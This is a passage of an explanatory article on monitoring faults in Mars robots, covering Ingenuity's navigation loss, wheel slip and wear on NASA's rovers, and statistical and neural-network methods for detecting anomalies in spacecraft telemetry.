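| What the monitor reads | What can happen over bland, sloping sand | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated speed and tilt | They match the flight plan | Errors that also mislead the controller |
| Number of tracked features | It falls | Features matched wrongly |
| Spread of features over the image | They shrink to one patch | Errors that affect the whole image |
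| The estimator's stated uncertainty | It grows, if the software registers the lack of data | Errors that the estimator's model leaves out |

Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, shows why it would be a mistake to monitor only the evidence used for navigation. The ground had plenty of texture, but the software lost a single image, and NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that every later image carried a slightly wrong timestamp. The software kept using these images to correct its estimates, and the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, though it still landed within five metres of its target. A feature count would have looked normal, but a simple limit on tilt would have caught the problem.

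### When an estimator understates its own uncertainty

An alarm that goes off when the uncertainty an estimator already calculates gets too large can fail if the designers' assumptions are false. The calculation depends on those assumptions, so the resulting figure can be far too small.

In the simplest Kalman filter, a new reading changes the variance of the estimate from P to

P_new = P × R / (P + R)

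where R is the variance that the designers assigned to the sensor's noise. The reading itself does not appear in this formula. As long as the filter accepts the reading, its stated uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the reading is right or wildly wrong.

A hypothetical drone drifts at a steady 1 m/s over blank sand, where the sharpest edge in view is its own shadow. The shadow travels with the drone, so it hardly moves in the image, and a tracker that locks onto it measures a speed of zero. The drone's speed estimator starts with the correct speed and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, treats each image as a fresh reading with the same standard deviation, and assumes constant speed.

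After 24 images, less than a second at Ingenuity's camera rate, the estimated speed is 0.04 m/s and the filter's stated standard deviation has fallen to 0.1 m/s. The true error is 0.96 m/s, almost ten times as large. The gate from the previous section accepts all the false readings. The first scores 1²/0.5 = 2 against a limit of 9, and each later one scores lower because the estimate has moved towards the zero speed implied by the shadow. The inertial unit can't reveal the error either, because an accelerometer reads the same in steady motion as at rest.

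The filter wrongly treats the 24 errors as independent, when they all come from the same shadow. If it counted the 24 images as one reading, the estimate would be 0.5 m/s, with a stated standard deviation of 0.35 m/s. The estimate would still be poor, but the stated uncertainty would be realistic, and a monitor that limited uncertainty to, say, 0.2 m/s would raise an alarm.

Engineers can check for this problem by flying a test vehicle and comparing the filter's speed estimates with a more accurate external measurement. If the stated uncertainty is right and the errors follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the errors should lie within two standard deviations. But a filter that passes this test over pebbles can still fail it over sand, so the test has to include ground where the tracker works poorly. It is unclear from JPL's announcement whether Ingenuity's filter understated its uncertainty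 on the last flight, because the announcement reports the loss of features but not the uncertainty that the filter calculated.

### Would an alarm have saved the helicopter?

Ingenuity had no second way to measure its sideways speed, and sand ripples surrounded it. One can reasonably object that an alarm would only have warned of a crash nobody could prevent.

Flight 71 largely supports the objection. The software did detect navigation trouble, and it responded by landing. This was a sensible default over most terrain. Flight 53 had also ended in an emergency landing, and NASA's *The Long Wait* shows the helicopter at that landing site the day before it flew again. But a gentle landing requires an accurate speed estimate, and the alarm on Flight 71 went off because that estimate had become unreliable.

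Finding a better landing spot would also have been hard. *Safe and Fuel-Efficient Motion Planning for Lunar Propulsive Drones* (2026) mentions that, after a software update, Ingenuity could use its camera to avoid risky ground before landing. This helps only if safer ground is in view and the helicopter can estimate its speed well enough to get there.

Ingenuity could perhaps have climbed, but this would have helped only if it had brought a rock or a ridge into view, or had kept the number of visible features from dropping to zero. From 24 m, the greatest height it ever reached, a camera covers four times as much ground as from 12 m. If features are evenly scattered, four times as many are in view, which halves the averaged error in the angular speed ω. But v = h × ω, and h has doubled, so the error in the speed v stays the same.

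The objection is much weaker for the weeks before the crash. The operators had 15 days between Flights 70 and 71 and another 12 before Flight 72. A monitor in their planning tools could have tracked the number of features from flight to flight and flagged the decline. But Flight 70 was no worse than the worst earlier flight, so a limit based on that earlier flight would not have raised an alarm. By then the helicopter was already among the ripples, so any route out would have started over the same kind of sand.

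The best time to act was therefore before Ingenuity flew over the sand. Rover operators already plan for this problem by pointing a rover's cameras at the most textured ground, as *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes. Ingenuity's navigation camera always faced down, so its operators could only choose a different route. A detour would have had drawbacks, and it was reasonable to take some risk with an aircraft that had flown 14 times as often as planned. But the team could have judged the size of that risk from a forecast of how many features each route offered.

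### Changes for later Mars aircraft

The investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features, and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong. Better telemetry might settle questions such as when the blades broke, though it would not save an aircraft.

JPL has since flown three research drones over desert in California, including dunes. Particle.news' *NASA Field Tests Sharpen Mars Drone Navigation in Death Valley* reports that certain camera filters helped the drones track the ground, and that the team also tested new software for landing safely in cluttered terrain. *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) evaluated recent tracking systems on images from Mars-like desert in Morocco. Systems that recognise a feature by a numerical description of its appearance were unreliable there, presumably because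 different patches of desert look so similar.

*Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents a navigation system that does not assume flat ground. It is meant for a proposed larger helicopter that would explore cliffs, craters and steep slopes. The system might have to start navigating by camera as high as 12,000 m, while the craft is still descending from space. It would correct the kind of error in the slope example above, but it still needs features to track.

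Heavier aircraft could also carry an independent speed sensor, such as a Doppler radar, which calculates speed from the change in frequency of its echoes and doesn't need visible texture. Weight severely constrained Ingenuity, but later helicopters may be able to carry more. NASA (2026) describes tests in which JPL spun new rotor blades until their tips exceeded the speed of sound, which should allow greater lift. JPL is also studying Mars Chopper, a concept about 20 times as heavy as Ingenuity.

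The next helicopters may fly sooner than that. NASA plans to launch SkyFall, a mission with 5 kg helicopters, in late 2028 and land it in autumn 2030. Its listed instruments include cameras and a ground-penetrating radar, but the radar is for studying what lies beneath the surface, and extra cameras would have the same difficulty over bare sand as Ingenuity's did.

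## Wheel slip and wheel wear on the Mars rovers

A Mars rover can turn its wheels for a long time without going anywhere, and sand often looks too uniform for a camera to show whether the rover is moving, as it did below Ingenuity. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and both later dug themselves into sand. Opportunity got out after five weeks, but Spirit never did. Rocks have been gradually tearing holes in the wheels of Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in 2012.

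### Why wheel turns cannot reveal slip

Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues, in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*, define slip as the reduction in distance travelled relative to the distance commanded:

slip = 1 − (distance travelled ÷ distance commanded)

The distance commanded is how far the rover would travel if its wheels didn't slip. Spirit and Opportunity had wheels 25 cm across, so ten turns should cover about 7.9 m. With 5 per cent slip the rover moves 7.5 m, with 50 per cent it moves 3.9 m, and with 99 per cent it moves 8 cm. The wheel sensors count ten turns in every case. Slip can exceed 100 per cent. Spirit once reached 125 per cent on a slope of more than 25 degrees, sliding back 25 cm for every metre commanded.

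Both rovers estimated their position mainly from wheel turns, which assumes the wheels barely slip. SpaceNews reported that Opportunity got only halfway up a sandy slope in February 2004, while its computer calculated that it had reached the target.

The inertial unit could not correct this. The rovers used it for tilt and heading but not for position, because its errors add up, as they did on Ingenuity. If an error of a hundredth of a degree in the estimated tilt were treated as real acceleration throughout a 50 m drive, which takes about 24 minutes, the estimated position would be off by more than 600 m.

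The remaining option was visual odometry, in which the rover's software compared images from before and after each short step. Ingenuity had a single navigation camera, but each rover had a pair side by side, so its software could calculate the distance to a feature from the two views. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that computing each step took nearly three minutes on average on the rovers' 20 MHz processor, and each step could be no longer than about 75 cm.

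*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports that a rover could cover 124 m in an hour if it only counted wheel turns, but 10 m if it ran visual odometry throughout. A 90 m drive would take 44 minutes without visual odometry and nine hours with it. Power and temperature usually limited driving to one and a half to two hours per sol, or Martian day. The operators therefore saved visual odometry for short drives on steep slopes, in loose sand, or with a wheel dragging.

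When the software found too few features or could not reach a solution, it kept the estimate from the wheels and the inertial unit. This was sensible on firm, level ground, where that estimate was accurate to within a few per cent. But smooth sand can both lack visible features and make the wheels slip, so the software fell back on assuming good grip where that assumption was least reliable. From February 2005, operators could limit how many such failures could occur before the rover stopped.

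Visual odometry could also converge on a wrong answer. On sol 235 Opportunity's cameras pointed at two small rocks and the rover's own shadow, and the software tracked mostly the shadow. As with the hypothetical drone in the previous section, the shadow moved with the machine and made it seem to stand still. The drone's monitor would miss a real movement, but a rover's slip check would calculate nearly 100 per cent slip and stop the rover unnecessarily.

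### How Opportunity dug itself in

By April 2005 Opportunity had spent four months crossing a plain of low sand ripples, covering more than 100 m on many sols. Biesiadecki and colleagues explain that the plain had almost no rocks and that none of its many ripples had yet endangered the rover. The operators worried more about craters and small depressions. In April 2004 they had uploaded software that could stop a drive if the suspension bent beyond preset limits, as it would when a wheel dropped into a hole.

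On 26 April, sol 446, Opportunity's operators planned a 90 m drive. JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights* reports that the wheels began to slip after nearly 40 m, in a ripple about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 m wide. They kept turning for the remaining 50 m or so of the planned distance, which would take about 24 minutes at full speed, but the churned tracks were only 2 m long. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) says the wheels dug themselves in more than 10 cm deep.

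The operators later named the ripple Purgatory. Its shape was only part of the problem. *Opportunity Sol 528 (Spirit Sol 549)* (2010), an entry in a rover driver's blog, Mars and Me, relays a colleague's explanation that Opportunity had just come down from another ripple and was pointing downward when it reached Purgatory, which made it more likely to bury itself.

Maimone and colleagues call these 50 m "blind driving", so visual odometry was not checking the rover's progress. Such drives routinely used the suspension check. *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* (Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) describes its use on the plain up to sol 410, 36 sols before the accident. The published accounts do not list every limit set for sol 446, but the table shows why the rovers' other checks could fail to trigger even if all were switched on.

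| Check | What it compared with a limit | Why spinning wheels could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | The current drawn by each motor | In loose sand a wheel can keep turning without stalling its motor |
| Tilt | The angle of the body | The rover can sink without tipping far |
| Suspension | Angles at three points in the suspension | Wheels that sink together bend it very little |
| Lack of progress | The estimated distance covered over several steps | Without visual odometry, the estimate counts wheel turns as progress |

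The last row is the easiest to misjudge, because a check for lack of progress seems suited to this hazard but can fail if the position comes from the wheels. The check worked well on Spirit when visual odometry supplied the position. At Purgatory, the same check using wheel odometry would have wrongly counted 50 m of progress.

Opportunity stopped only after a turn at the end of the planned drive, because it had not turned as far as commanded. The inertial unit measured its heading independently of the wheels, so software could detect the mismatch. Leger and colleagues found that turning on the spot made the wheels sink further in soft soil, so checking for slip with a short turn every few metres could help to get the rover stuck.

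### A check that Spirit already had

The operators knew how to detect slip before Opportunity got stuck. In December 2004 Spirit's right rear wheel dug into loose soil and scooped up a rock the size of a potato, which jammed it. Removing the rock took about a week. Spirit's drivers then began using visual odometry for occasional "slip checks", which compared the distance covered in a short step with the distance commanded. On Spirit's sol 454, about two weeks before Opportunity got stuck at Purgatory, Spirit's software measured more than 90 per cent slip and stopped the drive. The wheels had sunk by almost half their height, and several rocks were about to fall into them.

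The two teams worked at the same laboratory, and several people drove both rovers, so poor communication is an unlikely explanation. Spirit was climbing hills where slip was common. Opportunity had crossed many ripples without trouble, which made it easy to leave out a check that took three minutes each time and had never been needed.

After the accident the operators used visual odometry to get Opportunity out, but reversed the usual response. They turned the wheels enough to drive 2 m at a time and let the rover continue as long as it had hardly moved. If the software measured substantial movement or failed to find a solution, the rover had to stop so that they could look back at the ripple. The sand had too few features for visual odometry, but the rover's tracks had enough. During the first eight sols Opportunity never moved more than 7 cm in a sol. On sol 484 the software failed three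 times in a row because the rover had moved too far for it to find the old features, and the rover stopped as planned.

From then on, Opportunity drove at most 5 m across sand before checking for slip over a 20 cm step. If each check takes three minutes, a 90 m drive takes a little over an hour and a half, which fits into a sol. The wheels can spin for about 5 m before the next check, instead of 50 m. SpaceRef quotes rover driver Scott Maxwell on a ripple called Telluride, where the new procedure stopped the rover as intended. Maimone and colleagues count sols 501 and 603 among the successful stops, after which driving could resume in one sol, compared with the 39 sols it had taken to leave Purgatory.

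### Should the limit be 20, 30 or 40 per cent?

Slip checks also stopped drives that were going well. Mars and Me's *Opportunity Sol 521 (Spirit Sol 542)* describes a drive by Opportunity in July 2005 that ended after 10 of its planned 16 m. Visual odometry had produced a couple of wrong results, and the software calculated a slip of 32.5 per cent when the limit was 30. On a 20 cm step, that difference is half a centimetre.

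The project had just raised the slip limit to 40 per cent, but the blog's author wanted to lower it to about 20. When visual odometry worked properly on that drive, it measured slip of about 5 per cent or less, so a reading above 20 was probably wrong. He wanted the rover to stop then, because it might otherwise use a false position and steer into a ripple instead of along the trough beside it.

His colleague Jeng talked him out of it. Jeng said Opportunity could climb these ripples and would keep heading roughly south even if the false readings threw off its position estimate. If the rover did get bogged down, the ground in view would stay the same from one image to the next. The software was not designed for that, so visual odometry would fail to find a solution, and the separate limit on failures would then stop the rover.

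Jeng had the better argument about digging in. A rover with 99 per cent slip moves only 2 mm in a 20 cm step, so limits of 20 and 40 per cent would both catch it easily. A lower limit could help with moderate slip or a bad position estimate, but it would also stop more healthy drives. Neither man knew why the false readings had occurred, because the data that might have explained them was still on Mars. This was a good reason to be nervous about either limit, since an error that made slip look too small would pass both.

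The right limit also depends on the terrain. On the plain, 40 per cent was about eight times the normal slip. In the hills where Spirit was driving, slip could go from 15 to 60 per cent between one 60 cm step and the next, so the same limit could stop an ordinary climb. Biesiadecki and colleagues report that an early limit of 40 per cent in Spirit's lack-of-progress check was too sensitive, and that they later let the rover continue until slip was close to 100 per cent. Leger and colleagues describe a usual limit of about 50 per cent for Spirit's drives. With a high limit, the wheels can dig in further before the alarm, which can leave little margin, as the rocks beside Spirit's wheels on sol 454 showed.

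Inspecting the ground beforehand did not always reveal how much a rover would slip. Spirit once slipped 95 per cent on a 16-degree slope, 30 m beyond a 19-degree slope where it had slipped only 15 to 20 per cent. High-resolution colour images showed no difference in the soil between the two slopes.

Even with the right limit, a slip check can fail if software runs it at the wrong moment. Mars and Me (2010) recounts another drive, on which Opportunity reached the time of day when it had to stop, but its commands still ran a slip check. The rover had not moved, so the software classified it as stuck and blocked further driving, including a turn that would have pointed its antenna in a better direction. The operators missed some images they needed for planning the next drive. The slip formula assumes that the wheels have carried out the commanded motion, but if they haven't turned, even a healthy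 rover should report zero distance travelled.

### Spirit breaks through a crust

Spirit got stuck in April 2009 at a place the operators called Troy. Its progress fell sharply over several short drives, whereas Opportunity had spun its wheels unnoticed throughout a long drive in 2005.

Spirit moved 1.68 m on 23 April and 1.11 m on 26 April (NASA, *Spirit Slipping in Soft Ground, Sol 1889*). On 28 April it moved about 14 cm (JPL, *Spirit's View from "Troy"*, 2009). Five more drives by 6 May added only a few centimetres in total. The operators measured slip above 99 per cent and then suspended driving to test possible manoeuvres with a rover on Earth.

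Spirit had little warning that the ground was soft. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, describe a thin, sulphate-rich crust over loose sand on the side of a shallow crater 8 m wide. JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871* adds that a darker top layer covered the soft soil until the wheels broke through it. Spirit's cameras could photograph this layer but not measure how much weight it would bear, and the rover could test the ground ahead only by driving onto it.

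Images that Spirit took before it got stuck contained a clue to the hazard. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* describes a map made from those images. After the map-makers subtracted the general slope of the area, the map showed a slight depression under the rover's left wheels. But a depression doesn't necessarily contain soft sand, and a rule against crossing every faint dip would exclude a lot of safe ground.

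Poor progress was also not unusual for Spirit by then. Its right front wheel had stopped working in 2006, so it drove backward on five wheels and dragged the sixth. NASA's *Status Reports* (2009) records one drive of 1.4 m and then two of about 2 m in loose soil a few weeks earlier. A monitor that compared the 1.68 m drive on 23 April with those would not have flagged it. It would have flagged the 14 cm drive on 28 April, but the wheels had begun to sink five days before.

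JPL's account gives the measured slip but not the limits set on those drives. The detailed papers on the rovers' checks date from several years earlier, so it is uncertain which checks were active on each drive at Troy. Even a strict slip limit could have taken effect only after the wheels had lost their grip, so it might have prevented some of the later digging but not the break in the crust.

Slip was also a poor guide during the rescue. NASA's *Mission News* (2010) reports that on 16 December 2009 the wheels turned far enough to cover 10 m, while Spirit moved about 2 mm forward and sank 4 mm. On 14 January 2010 they turned far enough to cover 30 m, and the rover moved about 3 cm backward and rose 1 cm. Slip was 99.98 per cent on the first drive and 99.9 per cent on the second. A monitor that measured only slip would hardly distinguish the drive that was burying the rover from the one that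 was lifting it out.

By then a second wheel had failed, and the approaching winter would bring too little sunlight to keep driving. On 26 January NASA declared Spirit a stationary research platform. Opportunity had also driven its left wheels partly into a ripple on 23 April 2009, the day Spirit began to sink. JPL reports that Opportunity backed up 28 cm on the next sol and 3.7 m on the sol after that, then took another route.

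### Warning signs in Spirit's front wheel

The loss of Spirit's front wheel had made the trap at Troy more dangerous, and the wheel had shown signs of trouble long before it failed. Maimone and colleagues report that from sol 125 it drew more current than any other wheel. By sol 154, according to Leger and colleagues, it drew over twice as much. The other wheels were a useful reference because they were on the same rover, crossing similar ground. A fixed limit set to catch a stalled motor would have missed this slower rise.

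The operators suspected that lubricant had spread unevenly inside the drive. They heated the motor for two sols without success, then drove backward and dragged the wheel whenever they could, to preserve any life it had left. About four months later the current was normal again, probably because rest and daily temperature changes had redistributed the lubricant.

The wheel stopped in March 2006. A test then indicated a break in its electrical circuit, but NASA found no clear explanation. In December 2009 the wheel unexpectedly turned again for about three and a half minutes. The high current had been a real warning, but engineers could not tell from it how long the wheel would last, and the wheel was not necessarily safe once the current returned to normal.

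### Holes in Curiosity's wheels

Curiosity weighs about 900 kg, roughly five times as much as Spirit. Its six aluminium wheels are 50 cm across, with skin only 0.75 mm thick between the raised treads to save weight. Engineers expected dents and some holes. In late 2013, after the rover had driven about 4.5 km, photographs showed that the damage was growing much faster than before.

The rover had reached ground with sharp rocks fixed firmly in place. Experience with earlier rovers had prepared the engineers for sand, loose rocks, and fairly flat bedrock. A loose rock can roll aside or sink under a wheel, but a fixed rock stays in place while the other five wheels push the sixth against it, until the wheel's thin skin breaks. Repeated bending then spreads the cracks.

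A wheel with several holes can still turn and grip almost normally, so motor current, tilt and slip can all stay within their limits while the damage grows. The variable that matters is the total damage since landing. Engineers often estimate such a total with Miner's rule, which they first used for metal fatigue. Adapted to driving distance, it reads

D = d₁/L₁ + d₂/L₂ + …

Here d₁ is the distance driven on one kind of ground, and L₁ is the distance the wheel would last if it drove only on that ground. The other terms are defined the same way for other kinds of ground, and the wheel is worn out when D reaches 1.

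Suppose a wheel would last 100 km on smooth ground but only 10 km on sharp rock. A 40 m drive over sharp rock uses up 0.4 per cent of the wheel's life. A monitor that allows up to 2 per cent per drive will never raise an alarm on such drives, yet 250 of them will destroy the wheel. Predicting wear from past drives can also mislead. After 3 km on smooth ground the wheel has used 3 per cent of its life, so an engineer who extends this trend will expect 4 per cent after the next kilometre. If that kilometre crosses sharp rock, the wheel will have used 13 per cent.

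The rule treats every kilometre on the same ground as equally harmful, but a torn wheel bends more easily and may wear faster near the end of its life. The lifetimes also have to come from tests on ground like that on Mars, and before 2013 nobody knew to include enough sharp, fixed rocks. The wheels therefore need inspection even with a good model.

Curiosity's operators began photographing the wheels regularly with the camera on the rover's arm, and chose smoother routes where they could. In February 2014 they drove over a small dune to reach a valley with fewer sharp rocks. In the invented example, replacing 500 m of sharp rock with a 3 km detour on smooth ground cuts the wear from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. But at 50 m per sol the detour takes another 50 sols, and crossing a soft dune brings back the risk of getting stuck.

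In 2017 NASA added traction control software. A wheel climbing over a rock has to travel further than one on level ground, so if all six wheels turn at the same speed, they push and drag against each other. The software estimated the right speed for each wheel from the movement of the suspension. In tests on Earth it reduced the load on the front wheels by about 20 per cent and on the middle wheels by about 11 per cent.

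In March 2017, when Curiosity had driven 16 km, the operators found a more serious kind of damage during an inspection. Two treads on the left middle wheel had broken since the previous images in January. Tests on Earth suggested that a wheel with three broken treads had used about 60 per cent of its life, so the operators could gauge the damage by counting broken treads in photographs. By June 2022 that wheel had lost five of its 19 treads. The operators had lengthened the interval between inspections from 500 m to 1,000 m because traction control seemed to be slowing the wear, but they then returned to 500 m. Curiosity had driven about 35 km by August 2025 and was still going. Tests on Earth indicate that the rover can continue on the rim if the middle of a wheel gives way.

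## Detecting change while every value is within its limits

Motor current, tilt and slip could all stay within their limits while holes spread across Curiosity's wheels. Ordinary spacecraft can also develop faults while every telemetry value is within its limits. Their telemetry is convenient for studying this problem because operators record many variables for years and write reports when something goes wrong. Researchers can therefore run a new monitor on old data and count how many of the reported faults it would have detected.

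### Forecasting telemetry from a satellite and a rover

In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) collected 105 anomalies in 82 telemetry channels from the incident reports of two NASA missions, the Curiosity rover and the soil-moisture satellite SMAP. They classed 62 as "point" anomalies, which well-set alarms or a comparison of single values with past ones would probably have caught. The other 43, or 41 per cent, were "contextual", meaning that the values were abnormal mainly for that moment. A heater that draws its normal power at the wrong time of day would be an example.

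The researchers trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a type of neural network suited to sequences, for each channel. Each network predicted the channel's next value from the previous 250 values, one per minute, and a record of which parts of the craft had received commands.

The monitor took the size of each residual and smoothed it over time, so that one bad prediction would not raise an alarm. To set its threshold, it tried values between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean of the previous 35 hours of residuals and picked the one that best separated a few large residuals from the rest. A final pruning step dropped alarms whose peaks were not clearly higher than the largest normal residual.

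The monitor detected 84 of the 105 anomalies (80.0 per cent) and raised 12 false alarms, so 87.5 per cent of its alarms were real. It detected 90 per cent of the point anomalies but only 69 per cent of the contextual ones. Without pruning, it would have detected slightly more anomalies (84.8 per cent), but more than half of its alarms would have been false.

The twelve false alarms came from about 500,000 values. In a pilot with SMAP's operators, the system processed over a million values a day from more than 700 channels, which at the same rate would produce about 24 false alarms a day. Hundman and colleagues warn that the experiment overstated the system's precision, because every data stream they tested contained an anomaly. In the pilot, they suppressed weak alarms and confirmed several real anomalies, but they still considered false alarms a major obstacle because investigating even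 a couple can put busy engineers off a new tool.

The method is also poorly suited to slow wear. It uses about four hours of data to forecast one minute ahead. The hypothetical drive motor from the first section, which warms by 1 °C a day, gets 0.0007 °C hotter in a minute. The forecast would follow the temperature up, and the residual would stay close to zero.

### Were the test cases too easy?

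In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argued that many benchmarks for detecting anomalies in time series were too easy to show whether methods were improving. In about half of the examples in the NASA benchmark, the abnormal values differed from the normal ones by orders of magnitude. In others, a changing signal suddenly became exactly constant. They considered perhaps 10 per cent of the NASA examples even mildly challenging.

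A single line of code found the anomalies in 316 of 367 time series from a Yahoo collection. The line's parameters were tuned to each series, so this doesn't show that it would work on new data. But if one line can separate the anomalies at all, a neural network's high score on the same data is weak evidence that anyone needs the network.

Wu and Keogh also describe a scoring problem that matters for gradual faults. They imagine a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch of product each night. A monitor that flags only the first night could save all ten batches, while one that flags only the last could save one. Hundman and colleagues gave full credit for any overlap between an alarm and a labelled anomaly, so their score would not reward the earlier warning.

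Some scoring rules make even a useless monitor look good. *PaAno* (2026) criticises "point adjustment", a convention that counts every moment of an anomaly as detected if the monitor flags at least one of them. Suppose a recording of 2,000 readings contains one anomaly that lasts for 100 readings. A monitor that flags 5 per cent of readings at random will catch about five abnormal readings and raise about 95 false alarms. It will almost certainly flag at least one abnormal reading, so point adjustment counts all 100 as detected. This raises the monitor's recall from 5 to 100 per cent and its precision from 5 to about 51 per cent.

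Researchers disagree about how many anomalies a test series should contain. Wu and Keogh think each series should ideally contain exactly one, because this makes scores easy to interpret. *PaAno* lists that restriction among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier benchmarks. Both positions have merit, but a test for operational use should include some series with no anomalies and some with several, because an operator has to handle weeks of both kinds.

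Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) tried to meet these objections in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, which uses 17.5 years of data from two satellites. Spacecraft operations engineers helped to label 844 events, which cover less than 2 per cent of the data. Most are "rare nominal events", such as manoeuvres and resets that operators had commanded, rather than faults.

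The table compares the performance of two monitors, one using a version of the method by Hundman and colleagues with pruning and the other using a simple rule based on five standard deviations. Precision and recall run from 0 to 1 and are based on whole events.

| Data | Forecasting: precision | Forecasting: recall | Simple rule: precision | Simple rule: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.288 | 0.169 |
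| First satellite, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.002 | 0.761 |
| Second satellite, 11 channels | 0.978 | 0.540 | 0.061 | 1.000 |
| Second satellite, all channels | 0.058 | 0.964 | 0.203 | 0.972 |

With a few channels, forecasting produced almost no false alarms but missed about half of the events. With all channels, it caught most events, but false alarms far outnumbered correct ones. The smaller tests contained fewer events, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But when Kotowski and colleagues trained an unpruned version on all channels and tested it on the smaller sets, precision was again much lower. More channels create more chances for a false detection, and because the channels are linked, a false detection in one often spreads to others.

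On the second satellite's full data, the simple rule did better than the neural network, but neither is a good guide to real faults there. The test period contained nine anomalies among hundreds of harmless events, and no method identified the nine accurately. A reset looks the same in the telemetry whether or not an operator commanded it, but only an uncommanded reset is an anomaly. A monitor therefore needs data on which commands the craft received and their normal effects. Hundman and colleagues had given their networks only the name of the module each command concerned, and identified richer command data as the main improvement to make.

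*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses this benchmark to study monitors that run on small local computers instead of large ones in a control centre. Running locally could shorten the delay before an alarm, but it doesn't make a harmless reset easier to distinguish from a harmful one.

### Adding up small deviations

A much older method works directly on slow or slight changes. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total of how far readings exceed their normal value:

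S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, m is the normal mean, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each time so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up. If the total S would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The monitor keeps a second total in the same way for readings below the mean, which makes the test two-sided.

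The next table measures everything in standard deviations and uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The readings are invented.

| Reading | Deviation from normal | Change in S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | +1.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 5.3 |

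The ninth reading raises an alarm, although every reading was less than two standard deviations from normal. A limit at three standard deviations would not have raised one.

To estimate how much time this saves, suppose the mean rises by half a standard deviation and stays there. With limits three standard deviations either side of the old mean, a reading raises an alarm only if it is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the new mean or 3.5 below it. The chance of that is about 0.62 + 0.02 = 0.64 per cent per reading, so an alarm takes 1/0.0064, or about 155, readings on average.

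When the shift equals k, the cumulative sum detects it after an average of about (h + 1.166)² readings, which is 38 for h = 5. This figure and the others for the cumulative sum below come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. They are calculated on the assumption that the readings are independent and their scatter follows a bell curve.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Limit at 3 standard deviations | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
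|---|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 370 readings | 469 | 369 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 140 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 11 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of 0.5 four times as fast as the limit does, with slightly fewer false alarms. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they most want to catch, which is why k = 0.25 does better still in that row. The ordinary limit is faster for large jumps. If the mean jumps by three standard deviations, the limit takes two readings on average to detect it and the cumulative sum takes about three, so it makes sense to run both.

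The cumulative sum also gains little over the residual check if a fault grows quickly. The drive motor warms by half a standard deviation a day, so without scatter its cumulative sum with k = 0.5 would pass 5 on the sixth day, the same day the residual check from the first section raises an alarm. If the bearing wore ten times more slowly, the residual check would have an even chance of raising an alarm within about a month, and the cumulative sum within about three weeks.

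### A hundred thousand channels

The difference is much larger when a system has so many channels that engineers must set every threshold very high. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) examines a proposed orbital data centre with 100,000 channels, each tested once a second, for a total of 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alarms caused by chance alone to one every ten days, each channel's threshold must be about 6.8 standard deviations from normal.

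According to the study, such thresholds make slow faults hard to detect. Its formula for the chance of detection implies that if the mean of one channel shifts by half a standard deviation, the average wait for an alarm is about 6.3 billion readings, or 200 years at one reading a second.

A cumulative sum with k = 0.25 and h of about 46 would have a similar false-alarm rate. By Siegmund's approximation, it would detect the same shift after about 180 readings, or three minutes.

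The three-minute figure depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real telemetry. Temperatures one second apart are not independent, since a component that is slightly warm now will still be slightly warm a second later. The cumulative sum would therefore count the same fluctuation many times, as the hypothetical drone's estimator did with the drone's shadow. The normal mean also has to be set very accurately. If engineers set it 0.3 standard deviations too low, a healthy channel would raise a false alarm after about 13 minutes on average.

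The study's solution is to combine several kinds of check. Hard limits protect against immediate danger, while checks on persistence and rate of change protect individual components. Residuals calculated from several variables help with diagnosis, and comparisons across the fleet help predict failures. This seems sensible, because a hard limit can trigger at once without a good estimate of the mean, and the slower checks can use more evidence.

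### When the baseline follows the fault

Another way to accumulate evidence is an exponentially weighted average, which gradually forgets old readings:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

With λ = 0.1, the latest reading has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and the one before that 8.1 per cent. Averaging cancels much of the scatter, so if single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average has one of only 0.23σ. A threshold at three standard deviations of the average is therefore 0.69σ from normal. After a lasting shift of 1σ, the average crosses that threshold in about 11 readings, while a limit on single readings takes 44 to detect the shift.

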